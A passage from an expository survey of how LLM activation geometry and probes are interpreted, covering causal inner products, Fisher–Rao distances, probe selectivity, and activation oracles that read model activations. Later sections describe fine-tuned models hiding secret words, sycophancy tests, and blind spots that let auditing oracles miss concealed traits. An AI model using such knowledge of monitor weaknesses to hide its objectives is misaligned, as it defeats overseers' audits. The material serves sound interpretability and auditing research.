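An inner product is a rule for computing lengths and angles. We can write one as *x*ᵀ*My*, where *M* is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. The usual rule sets *M* to the identity matrix. Since we can change the usual angles by choosing a different *A*, we need a reason to prefer that rule over others.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) propose choosing *M* so that all causally separable concepts are perpendicular, and they call the resulting inner product a causal inner product. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other. Language and gender are separable, because English and French both have words for a king and a queen. The concepts English-or-French and English-or-Russian are not separable, because a word can't be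 French and Russian at once.

Finding one directly would require a long list of concepts, so they add an assumption. If we draw a token evenly from the vocabulary, learning its value on one concept should tell us little about its value on a separable one. They also suppose that there are *d* mutually separable concepts whose directions span the whole space. One inner product that then qualifies is

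*M* = Cov(*u*)⁻¹

where Cov(*u*) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together. When *A* stretches the space, the covariance matrix changes in a way that exactly cancels the stretch. Angles measured with this *M* therefore stay the same.

That stability doesn't show that the geometry is the right one, because covariances that weight the tokens differently are just as stable. For example, weighting each token by its frequency in ordinary text would give different angles that *A* also leaves unchanged. Park and colleagues weight all tokens equally because ordinary text mixes unrelated concepts. If French text were mostly about men, for instance, language and gender would be correlated. Their reason is sensible, but it comes from a view about what concepts are rather than from the activations.

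The proposal also does not fully determine the matrix. A symmetric matrix has *d*(*d* + 1)/2 independent entries, and making *d* concepts perpendicular to one another fixes *d*(*d* − 1)/2 of them, which leaves *d* free. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these. If the four words were the whole vocabulary, requiring animacy and number to be perpendicular would rule out the stretched version of the square but allow any rectangle. The choice of rectangle would then determine whether dog is closer to dogs, as it is when the rectangle is narrow along the number axis, or to stone, as it is when the rectangle is narrow along the animacy axis.

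Their experiments used LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters and 27 concepts, most of them from a standard set of word analogies. For all but one concept, the differences between paired words lined up much better than differences between random words. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, while related ones, such as the verb forms, were less close to perpendicular. They also used the inner product to turn word differences into steering vectors. Adding the male-to-female vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word.

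The right angles are the weakest part of this evidence because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a 2025 critique by Golechha and colleagues, reports that the same orthogonality appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. The steering results are more informative because they could have failed. A vector for gender might also have changed capitalisation, but in the examples shown it did not.

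The word pairs are also a problem. Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that "king" and "queen" differ in gender but also in their first letter and their rank in a deck of cards. A concept such as truthfulness has no such pairs, since no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue.

### Probes and displacements

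*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a claim about representations is incomplete until it specifies which changes to the activations merely redescribe them. These changes form a group, which means that we can combine and undo them. A complete claim specifies the group, the kind of object (such as a direction or a subspace), the procedure that produces the object, and the property the object is claimed to have. If we redescribe the activations, the procedure should produce the same object, redescribed in the same way, and the property should still hold.

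The larger the group, the fewer properties survive:

| Changes that count as redescription | What survives | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | What a linear readout can recover, the dimension of a subspace, whether two displacements are parallel | Angles, nearest neighbours |
| Rotations and uniform rescaling | Angles, ratios of distances, nearest neighbours | Absolute lengths and distances |
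| Rotations only | Lengths and distances | The values of single coordinates |

A displacement is a difference between activations, such as the step from *dogs* to *dog*. A linear probe is a list of weights for reading activations. When an invertible matrix *A* is applied to the activations, a displacement *v* becomes *Av*, but a probe *w* must become *A*⁻ᵀ*w* to keep giving the same values. Researchers often treat displacements and probes as interchangeable anyway, because a computer stores both as a list of *d* numbers.

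In the original square, the displacement from plural to singular is (0, 2) and the probe for number is (0, 1). They point the same way, so we could use either one to turn *dogs* into *dog*. In the stretched version, the displacement is (2, 0.2) and the probe is (0, 10). Adding the displacement to *dogs*, at (0, −0.1), gives (2, 0.1), which is *dog*. Adding 0.02 times the probe gives (0, 0.1), which is *stone*. Both steps raise the number reading by the same amount, but the second also changes the word from an animal to a thing.

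Yao and colleagues find published work in which researchers add probe weights to activations or compute the cosine between a probe and a steering vector. These operations treat probe weights and activations as the same kind of object, which makes sense only after someone has chosen an inner product to convert one into the other. Fitting a probe can also introduce a choice of geometry without the researcher noticing. A common method penalises large weights, and stretching the activation space changes which weights count as large.

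Refusal shows how one direction can play several roles. The length of the refusal vector mattered when Arditi's group added it to activations, but only its orientation mattered when they deleted the direction. Deletion also depends on angles, because it removes the component along the direction and keeps whatever is perpendicular to it. Stretching the space would change what is perpendicular to the direction, so the same operation would keep different information.

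### Which stretches can an architecture absorb?

So far, *A* has been any invertible matrix, but normalisation in a transformer rules out most of these matrices. The residual stream can still be rotated freely, because rotations don't change the size that normalisation divides by. Most stretches do change it. The matrix *A* from the example leaves (1, 0) unchanged but shrinks (1, −1) to (0, −0.1), which is about 14 times shorter. Normalisation would then scale the first vector as before but enlarge the second far more, and no fixed matrix placed after normalisation could correct both.

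Rescaling the residual stream uniformly doesn't change the model's output. If we double the embedding and everything the blocks write to the stream, normalisation removes the factor of two each time. Angles and ratios of distances in the stream stay the same, but absolute distances double.

In *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that this freedom extends further. Because each layer adds to the stream and matrix multiplication is linear, they say, any *A* that can be applied at the output can also be applied to all hidden activations. They therefore reject ordinary angles and define a new inner product, which makes the basic units of a learned dictionary as close to perpendicular as possible. But their description of the model leaves out normalisation. Each block's reading matrix could absorb *A* if there were no normalisation, but when there is, the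 argument works for rotations and rescaling and not for stretches in general. Hu and colleagues may have other reasons for preferring their inner product, but this one doesn't apply to the models they studied.

Rescaling a model's weights can change the angles between activations at one point in the network but not at a neighbouring point. For example, if the final matrix is separate from the embedding, we can multiply one learned gain in the final normalisation by ten and divide the matching entry of every token vector in that matrix by ten. The scores stay the same, but the angles just after the gains change, unlike those just before them.

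Attention allows much more stretching. An attention head computes a query vector *q* for one position and a key vector *k* for another, and the score *q*ᵀ*k* determines how much the first position draws on the second. This has the same form as the output score, so we can replace *q* by *Aq* and *k* by *A*⁻ᵀ*k* for any invertible *A* without changing the score. We can make this change entirely in the weights that produce queries and keys, which leaves the residual stream unchanged. Many models also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position (RoPE). Yao and colleagues show that in these models we can only rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates separately. If we rescale one pair more than another, the angles still change. A model that also normalised its queries and keys would have less freedom.

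This matters for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory on long texts by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that it works. But two sets of weights that compute the same function could lead it to discard different tokens. They suggest comparing two keys by how much the attention score would change, on average over the model's queries, if one key replaced the other:

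distance² = average of (*q*ᵀ(*k*₁ − *k*₂))²

This stays the same under every allowed *A*, because it uses only scores that the model actually computes.

One can object that training produces one particular set of weights, and the angles between its keys are as real as anything else about it. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that the angles are facts about those weights and the training run that produced them, and that anyone who generalises from them must show that other runs give similar angles. The disagreement is partly about the word "model". If it means a function, then only what all equivalent networks share is a fact about the model, and those networks may include ones with extra matrices that undo a stretch before each normalisation. If it means a set of weights within a fixed architecture, angles in the residual stream have a much better claim to be facts about the model.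 Even an angle that stays the same under every redescription may have no meaning, because the model may never compute anything that depends on it.

### Measuring distance by what the model predicts

Another approach is to measure distances between predictions instead of activations. For two probability distributions *p* and *q* over the same tokens, the Fisher–Rao distance is

2 arccos(√(*p*₁*q*₁) + √(*p*₂*q*₂) + …)

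It gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. With two possible tokens, raising the probability of one from 0.001 to 0.01 moves the distribution by about 0.14, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.509 moves it by only 0.02.

Chentsov proved that, apart from the choice of units, this is the only way of measuring distances between predictions that doesn't change under transformations that preserve statistical information. For example, splitting one outcome into two spellings that always occur in the same proportion doesn't change any distances. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) uses this to argue that behaviour has a privileged geometry even though activations don't. Reparameterisation doesn't change the predictions, so it can't change the distances between them.

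Picozzi ran ten models on the same texts, computed the distance between each pair of a model's predictions, and checked whether different models ranked the pairs of texts similarly from nearest to farthest. The models included transformers and other architectures and had between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for Fisher–Rao distances between predictions, compared with 0.62 for distances between middle-layer activations and 0.61 for distances between last-layer activations. Different vocabularies don't seem to explain the agreement, since the correlation was 0.91 across tokenizers when Picozzi compared predictions only by the first byte of the remaining text.

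Picozzi also applied random uneven stretches to the activations, with compensating changes to keep the model's behaviour the same. Agreement between activation geometries fell steadily. Agreement between output geometries stayed constant within numerical precision, which was guaranteed because the stretches didn't affect the output probabilities. The test shows how sensitive the activation measures are to such changes, but a normalised residual stream couldn't absorb most of them without extra matrices.

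The higher agreement isn't strong evidence that the models share concepts, because all of them learned to predict human text and accurate ones should make similar predictions. Picozzi gives a similar explanation, which has experimental support. Models trained on pairs of artificial languages acquired the geometry of whichever language they learned, and switching the architecture made almost no difference. The lower figures for activations may partly reflect how they were measured, since a few very large coordinates can dominate distances in the residual stream.

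We can carry the output geometry back to an internal layer by measuring a small change in an activation by its effect on the prediction. If *J* records how the final activation responds to small changes at the chosen layer, the squared length of a small change δ is

δᵀ*J*ᵀCov_p(*u*)*J*δ

Here Cov_p(*u*) is the covariance of the token vectors, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each token. Half of this quantity should approximate the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. In 99 tests on 11 models, the ratio of actual to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

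At the output, the Fisher–Rao geometry is closely related to the causal inner product. Applied to context vectors instead of token vectors, the causal inner product gives a small change δ a squared length of δᵀCov(*u*)δ, with all tokens weighted equally. Fisher–Rao weights tokens by the probabilities the model gives them, so the two agree wherever the model considers every token equally likely. Elsewhere, the Fisher–Rao length varies with context. When only "king" and "queen" are plausible, for instance, it depends almost entirely on the component of δ along the difference between their vectors.

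Park, Nief and colleagues, who earlier proposed the causal inner product, argue in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) that no flat geometry, with one inner product for the whole space, can capture the structure they are interested in. To steer the model, they convert an activation into the average of the token vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities, add the probe's weights to that average, and convert the result back into an activation. They prove that this changes the prediction as little as possible, measured by KL divergence, for a given change in the probe's reading. In an example with Gemma-3-4B, ordinary steering from a verb to its third-person form temporarily raised the probability of unrelated words such as "to", whereas the new method moved probability directly from "maintain" to "maintains".

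A geometry based on predictions is a limited guide to concepts. Fisher–Rao distance ignores similarities between tokens, so a context that makes "big" certain is as far from one that makes "large" certain as from one that makes "Tuesday" certain. It also ignores distinctions that don't affect the next prediction. In the four-word network, the verb depends only on number, so the distance between "dog" and "stone" is zero, although a probe could easily tell their activations apart.

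Exact coincidences of this kind are probably rare in large models. Picozzi cites work showing that much of a prompt can be reconstructed from the next-token distribution alone, so a lot of information reaches the output in some form. But "The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" can produce nearly the same prediction through different computations, and the distance between the predictions reflects almost none of that difference. A model that looks up a memorised sum and one that carries out the addition could have identical output geometries.

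## What does a probe's success show?

Distances between predictions leave out any distinction that doesn't affect the next token. Researchers usually look for such distinctions by training a probe on the activations. If the probe labels new inputs correctly, the activations contain something that correlates with the label. But we can't tell from the probe's accuracy alone how much of it comes from what the probe learned in training rather than from the activations, or which of several overlapping concepts the probe detects.

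### Training and testing a probe

Suppose we want a linear probe that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. We label a set of prompts, record the model's activations for them and set some of the prompts aside. We then adjust the probe's weights and threshold to classify as many of the remaining prompts correctly as possible, while keeping the model's own weights fixed. Finally, we apply the probe to the prompts we set aside and count how many it classifies correctly.

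A probe can reach high accuracy just by always guessing the more common label, as in Allen's chess experiment. High accuracy can also come from the probe's own training, which is harder to account for. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. For instance, a large neural network could learn to detect harmful requests from the raw letters of a prompt, and we wouldn't conclude that the letters represent harm.

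### How much can a linear probe fit?

A linear probe seems too simple to learn much by itself, but in a space with many dimensions it can fit almost anything. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the ways in which a flat boundary can sort *N* points in *d* dimensions into "yes" and "no". If the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on as far as *d* allows), the number is

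2 × [C(*N* − 1, 0) + C(*N* − 1, 1) + … + C(*N* − 1, *d*)]

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For the four words at the corners of a square, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, the same number of labellings as before. When there are at most *d* + 1 points, the sum in brackets includes every possible choice and comes to 2^(*N* − 1). The probe can then produce all 2^*N* labellings.

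Suppose each activation has 4,096 coordinates and we have 4,000 prompts. If the activations are in general position, we can label the prompts by flipping a coin and some linear probe will still get all 4,000 right. The same is true for each of the 2^4000 possible labellings, because a probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers (the weights and the threshold) and only 4,000 conditions to satisfy. Even with 8,194 prompts, linear probes could fit exactly half of all labellings. A perfect score on the training prompts is therefore almost no evidence about concepts.

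### What held-out data repairs

Testing the probe on new prompts solves this problem. A probe that has fitted 4,000 coin flips will be right about half the time on 1,000 new ones, and its chance of reaching 60% accuracy is less than one in a billion. If a probe for harmfulness reaches 90% on new prompts, the activations and the labels must share some pattern that extends beyond the training set.

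Testing a probe on held-out data can't show which pattern it detects, because a probe can pass by using any pattern that separates the classes in both the training and the test prompts. If all the harmful prompts came from one website and all the harmless ones from another, a probe that detected the first site's formatting would pass.

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which the model has a secret word and must not say it. They trained four copies in different ways for each of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag and book). Linear probes identified a copy's word from its activations almost perfectly, even when the prompt was unrelated to the game. But activations from every copy appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probes may have learned to recognise the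 individual copies. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this and claim only that the activations carry a signature of each model that correlates with its word.

If each copy's activations cluster tightly around their own average, the probe needs to sort only 20 points in a space with thousands of dimensions. By the counting result, it can do that for any assignment of words to copies, so the worry is serious. A stricter test would train the probe on three of the copies for each word and test it on the fourth.

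### Random labels that carry over to new sentences

Words recur as these copies do. A probe trained to tag each word's part of speech could memorize the usual tag for each word. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so the probe would still do well on held-out data. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorize in this way.

They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018 that predates most transformers, on a standard collection of hand-annotated English text. The real task was to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, with common tags more likely, and used it wherever the word occurred. For example, "cat" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo's training could not have taught it these labels, so a probe can succeed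 only by recognising the word and remembering its label. A probe that memorised perfectly would correctly label every word from its own training data, even in new sentences, plus a few others by luck.

They built a second control task for grammatical structure. In a dependency analysis, each word except the root attaches to another word, its parent. In "The dog runs", "dog" attaches to "runs". The real task was to identify the position of each word's parent. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: it always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

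Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with small neural networks that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For the dependency task, which involves pairs of words, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which multiplies the two words' activations through a matrix of weights. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and a few differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

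| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | Selectivity after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 16.6 |
| Part of speech, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 15.4 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| Dependency, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 6.2 |
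| Dependency, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

On parts of speech, the probes were almost equally accurate, but the networks learned the meaningless tags nearly as well as the real ones, so their 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorised a great deal, scoring 71.2% on the meaningless tags with 45 possible answers. On dependencies, the networks were clearly more accurate than the bilinear probe but hardly selective, so it is unclear whether they found structure that the bilinear probe missed or relied more on memorisation.

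The last column gives results for probes whose settings Hewitt and Liang chose with selectivity in mind. For parts of speech, shrinking the hidden layers from 1,000 units to 10 greatly improved selectivity and lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 points. A penalty on large weights helped most for dependencies. Training on fewer sentences helped for parts of speech, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of words, but hurt accuracy on dependencies. Stopping training early made little difference for parts of speech. Dropout, the most popular method at the time, randomly switches off units during training. It raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7 but did little for the networks, and at a common setting it made the two-layer part-of-speech probe slightly less selective.

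The probes also made different mistakes. The one-layer network often mistook singular names ending in *s*, such as "Systems" in a company's name, for plural names, while the linear probe did so much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the network separately detected signs that a word was plural and signs that it was a name, then combined them. If so, the activations contained only the parts of the distinction, and the network built it from them, much as multiplying the two coordinates of the square produced the class {dog, stones}.

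Hewitt and Liang's most surprising result concerns ELMo's two layers. Earlier studies had found that part-of-speech probes did better on the first layer, and their linear probe did too, with 97.2% accuracy against 96.6%. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. This is probably because the first layer is closer to the original words, so a probe can more easily identify the word and use its usual tag. Hewitt and Liang also ran the words through an untrained network. The linear probe scored 96.3% on its activations, almost as much as on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer would seem to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

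The reversal is less general than the paper's text implies. On dependencies, the bilinear probe's selectivity was slightly higher on the first layer (6.7 against 6.2), and only the network probe's was higher on the second. High selectivity also doesn't show that a layer represents parts of speech better. The second layer had higher selectivity because the control task was harder there, while accuracy on the real task fell a little. Hewitt and Liang present this as an alternative to the usual conclusion about the layers and leave open which one represents parts of speech better.

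### What selectivity leaves open

A selective probe can't have succeeded mostly by memorising individual words, but it may still have learned a different concept from the one its label names. The control task doesn't use the meaning of the real labels, so the control score can't distinguish between two concepts that agree on every labelled example.

Suppose our only examples from the square are dog, which we label "yes", and stones, which we label "no". The label might stand for animacy or for number, and a probe that reads either coordinate alone fits both examples. A common method of fitting a linear probe keeps the two groups as far from the boundary as possible. Here it would weight both coordinates equally, and dogs and stone would fall exactly on the boundary. We can tell which concept a probe has learned only from examples that the two concepts would label differently, such as dogs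 and stone. We can collect such examples only for alternative concepts that someone has thought of.

Control tasks also need to assign their random labels to something that appears in both the training and test sets. Many current probes classify whole prompts, each of which occurs only once. If we give every prompt a random label, the probe learns nothing in training that helps on the test set, so the control accuracy is about 50% and every probe looks selective. A useful control would assign random labels to something the prompts share, such as their topic, source or, in the secret-word experiment, the copy of the model that produced the activation.

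The results on parts of speech seem to favour simple probes, but researchers dispute whether simplicity makes a probe better, and some favour very complex ones.

### Language models as probes

A verbaliser is a language model used as a probe, so it has billions of adjustable numbers instead of a few thousand. It receives activations from another model, the target, and a question in ordinary language, then writes an answer. Researchers don't have to label data for each new question, but the answer could come from the verbaliser's own extensive knowledge instead of the activations.

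Activation oracles are verbalisers trained to answer questions of any kind (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, *Activation Oracles*, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the target model on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions given to a chatbot, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the ones whose activations it received.

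The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation. If *r* is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder and *h* is the one from the target, an early layer of the oracle replaces *r* with

*r* + |*r*| × *h*/|*h*|

where |*r*| and |*h*| are lengths. The oracle therefore receives the direction of *h* but not its length.

### Does the answer come from the activations?

A verbaliser can answer a question correctly without using anything in the activations beyond the input text. It might reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that, or it might have learned the answer in its own training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests both possibilities on two methods that came before activation oracles. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a model that has not been trained for the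 task, while LIT inserts a whole layer's activations into a model trained to answer questions about them.

They began with a benchmark from earlier studies, with questions about facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the input. As a baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the question, but no activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the baseline both averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. For Ministral 8B, the baseline averaged 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. Success on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a verbaliser extracts information beyond what is in the input text.

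Next they trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, and an ordinary copy of Llama answered the questions from the reconstruction. This method also averaged 64%. The activations therefore preserve enough of the text for a verbaliser to reach that score by reconstructing the input, although the experiment doesn't show that LIT works this way.

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbaliser's, Li and colleagues invented people with favourite foods, sports and other attributes, and fine-tuned a target model on biographies that the verbaliser had never seen. In one version, the attributes fitted the names, so a person's name hinted at their country. LIT named the country correctly 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3%, and the verbaliser's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled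 ones that the target had learned. With invented attributes as well as invented people, both methods scored zero on every question, so LIT had apparently guessed from the names in the first version.

They also reversed the experiment, so that the verbaliser had learned about the invented people and the target had not. A faithful verbaliser would have had nothing to report, but LIT still gave the "correct" answer between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. No attribute had more than ten possible values, so some of these answers were probably lucky guesses. Even so, the verbaliser was describing information that the target didn't have.

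Karvonen and colleagues also tested their oracles on harder cases, where neither explanation should work. In one version of the secret-word game, the word appeared nowhere in the text, and the oracle came from the original model, which had never learned it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On a recreation of the shuffled biographies, oracles for three open models averaged about 14%, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbaliser, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores are low but still good evidence that the oracles extract something the target learned in fine-tuning. The result for recovering a hidden instruction, 59% against 52%, is weaker evidence because the prompt contained the instruction in encoded form, so recovering the text might have been enough.

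### Same words, different states

A stricter control keeps the text the same and changes only what the target model is computing. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the released oracles this way in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* and found that they performed at or near chance. Their longer account, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, describes the test. The target worked on maths problems, some of which lacked necessary information. Jakkli et al. collected 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred in its reasoning about both complete and incomplete problems. The oracle had to judge from the activations for these words alone whether information was missing.

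The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions of a fragment in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the missing information, and in 59% of the cases where nothing was missing, it reported that something was. Its descriptions didn't distinguish the two situations, but the activations for those few words may not have carried the information at all. Only a separate probe could rule that out.

Jakkli and colleagues also ran an oracle without activations and asked it about topics that Chinese models avoid, such as the persecution of Falun Gong. It sometimes revealed more than it did with activations, evidently because it had learned the facts in its own training. With activations, the oracle did better at detecting slight changes made to the target's activations to make the target talk like a pirate, and it detected them before the target's text visibly changed.

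Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reply that some near-chance results come from how the answers were scored. Oracles based on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to everything, but the probability they assign to "Yes" still varies. On one test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), an oracle's answers were right only 50% of the time, yet it gave a random sycophantic example a higher probability of "Yes" than a random honest one 83% of the time (an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing). The scoring can explain low yes-or-no accuracy, but not the identical verdicts on the fragments or the AUC of only 0.60 that Jakkli and colleagues had already reported on their own sycophancy test.

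Bauer and colleagues also improved the training by splitting a model's written reasoning in two and asking the oracle about the second part, choosing questions that the text of the first part would not easily answer. With this and other changes, the score on their new benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where 0 is chance. The oracles became less vague and invented fewer details. But oracles trained further on specific classification tasks never beat simple linear probes, even though an oracle is a much larger readout.

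For questions about the content of the input, reconstructing the text may be the better method. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained one model to reconstruct the text from an activation and had another answer questions from the reconstruction. On Llama 3.1 8B this scored 0.61, compared with 0.42 for an activation oracle and 0.48 for the LatentQA method, which is essentially LIT. Part of the lead may come from a training stage that rewarded reconstructions using the same kinds of questions and the same judge as the evaluation. Before that stage the score was 0.46, still above the oracle's. A person can also read the reconstruction and see what the answer is based on, but the method doesn't show what the target model does with the text.

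### Blind spots

Verbalisers can also miss a concept that is present. Bersia and Gaintseva trained oracles on activations from their secret-word models. One might expect an oracle trained on a model that hides "leaf" to become especially good at finding "leaf", but it became especially bad at it. For models that gave clues and had trained only on the game, the share of secret words that the oracle named exactly depended on where its training activations came from:

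- from the original model, with no secret word: 94%
- from a model with a different secret word: 71%
- from a model with the same secret word: 35%

For models that had learned to refuse questions about the word, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

The information did reach the oracle. A linear probe on the oracle's own late activations still identified the secret word far more often than chance, although this probe may also have relied on recognising individual models. There is stronger evidence from Bersia and Gaintseva, who undid the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 and found that it again gave the word a much higher probability.

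Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues, in *Activation oracles significantly underperform*, found the same effect in smaller models with an unusual fondness for either Italian food or submarines. An oracle trained on a model fond of Italian food rarely detected that fondness, but it detected a fondness for submarines about as well as a neutral oracle did. They tentatively suggest that the oracle learns to ignore the trait because it affects the activations in every training example but no training question is about it. If they are right, an auditor needs an earlier version of the model without the trait. There may be no such version for traits that emerge gradually during the original training, and an oracle's failure to detect one of these traits would then be very weak evidence that the model lacks it.

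### The question is part of the readout

The answer depends on how the question is asked, even when the activations and the oracle are fixed. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) ran four oracles on 6,000 samples each of a secret-word game with 20 possible words. In one condition, the oracle wrote its answer freely and then stated its confidence as a number. In another, called forced choice, they computed the probability that the oracle gave to each of the 20 words and took the highest. The AUC here is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one.

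| Oracle | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, forced choice | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.96 |

The oracles pass one important control here. Without activations, their input would be the same for all 20 words, so they could be right at most 5% of the time. But their stated confidence is useless for judging whether an answer is correct. Gemma-2-9B's was "100" almost every time, and Qwen3.6-27B's was higher on average when its answer was wrong. Agreement among repeated answers is a much better guide. In a separate test, Bauer and colleagues kept only cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed. This left 19% of the cases and raised accuracy from 47% to 94%.

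When the oracle's free answer was wrong, it was usually something generic, such as "secret" or "password". Forced choice, in which the oracle picks from a list, found the right word in a third to a half of these cases. Someone who relied on free answers would have wrongly concluded that the activations didn't reveal the word. But forced choice can select only among concepts that someone has already proposed, and an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such list.

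### Descriptions that can rebuild an activation

Another way to check a description is to try to rebuild the activation from it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a short text, the other turns the text back into an activation, and both learn to make the result match the original. The method needs no labels for what the activations mean, apart from machine-written summaries used to start training. The reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

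A description can pass this test and still contain false statements. Given a text about a dynasty, for example, the system might describe the text as mentioning a particular king when it doesn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were wrong, and that claims repeated across neighbouring words were more reliable.

Correct statements can also be less informative than they look. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a check similar to a control task. Each fine-tuned model had its own target word, and the check counted how often descriptions of one model mentioned another's word. This was rare for most words. But for models based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with other target words, which explains much of the apparent success on the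 model whose target word was "book".

Reconstruction also doesn't determine what the words mean. If the first copy swapped "cat" and "dog" in every description, and the second copy learned to swap them back, the reconstructions would be exactly as good. We can scramble a sparse autoencoder's coordinates without changing its score for the same reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in their objective ties a description to the meaning of the activation. They keep the descriptions readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries of text and then penalising the first copy for drifting away from normal language. The words therefore get their usual meanings from that initial training.

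## How powerful may a readout be?

An activation oracle has billions of parameters and a linear probe has a few thousand, so the oracle can find concepts that the probe would miss. To say which concepts the activations contain, we need a reason to limit the readout's power at some level. If we set no limit, information theory implies that we learn about the input and nothing about the model. Each proposed limit avoids this result by adding an assumption. The same problem arises when researchers intervene on a network instead of probing it.

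### What an unrestricted probe measures

Let *X* be the input, *H* the activation and *T* some property of the input, such as whether it is a question. Write *I*(*T*; *H*) for the mutual information between *T* and *H*. The network computes *H* from *X* alone, so *H* can't contain anything about *T* that *X* lacks:

*I*(*T*; *H*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *X*)

This is the data-processing inequality. If different inputs always produce different activations, we can also recover *X* from *H*, so the inequality holds in both directions and the two quantities are equal.

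In 2020 Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued against the preference for simple probes. A probe's error gives a lower bound on the information in the activations, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complicated it is. But the amount of this information is a property of the text. If a model gives different inputs different activations, those activations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does, even if the model is untrained.

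*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with random weights gives different texts different activations with probability 1. For two texts to have the same activations, some weight would have to equal one exact value determined by the other weights, and a continuous distribution gives any single value a probability of zero. There are countably many pairs of texts, so the probability that at least one pair collides is also zero. The theorem applies to all the vectors in a layer taken together, ignores rounding and does not cover how training changes the weights.

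They also checked a small trained network on 1.28 million inputs and found no collisions, but some activations were extremely close together. In the last hidden layer, the closest pair of inputs with the same correct answer was about 0.0003 apart, while the closest pair with different answers was about 0.09 apart. The network had preserved distinctions that didn't matter to the task, but only as tiny differences. Mutual information counts these distinctions in full, even though a little noise would erase them.

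### Usable information and a parity

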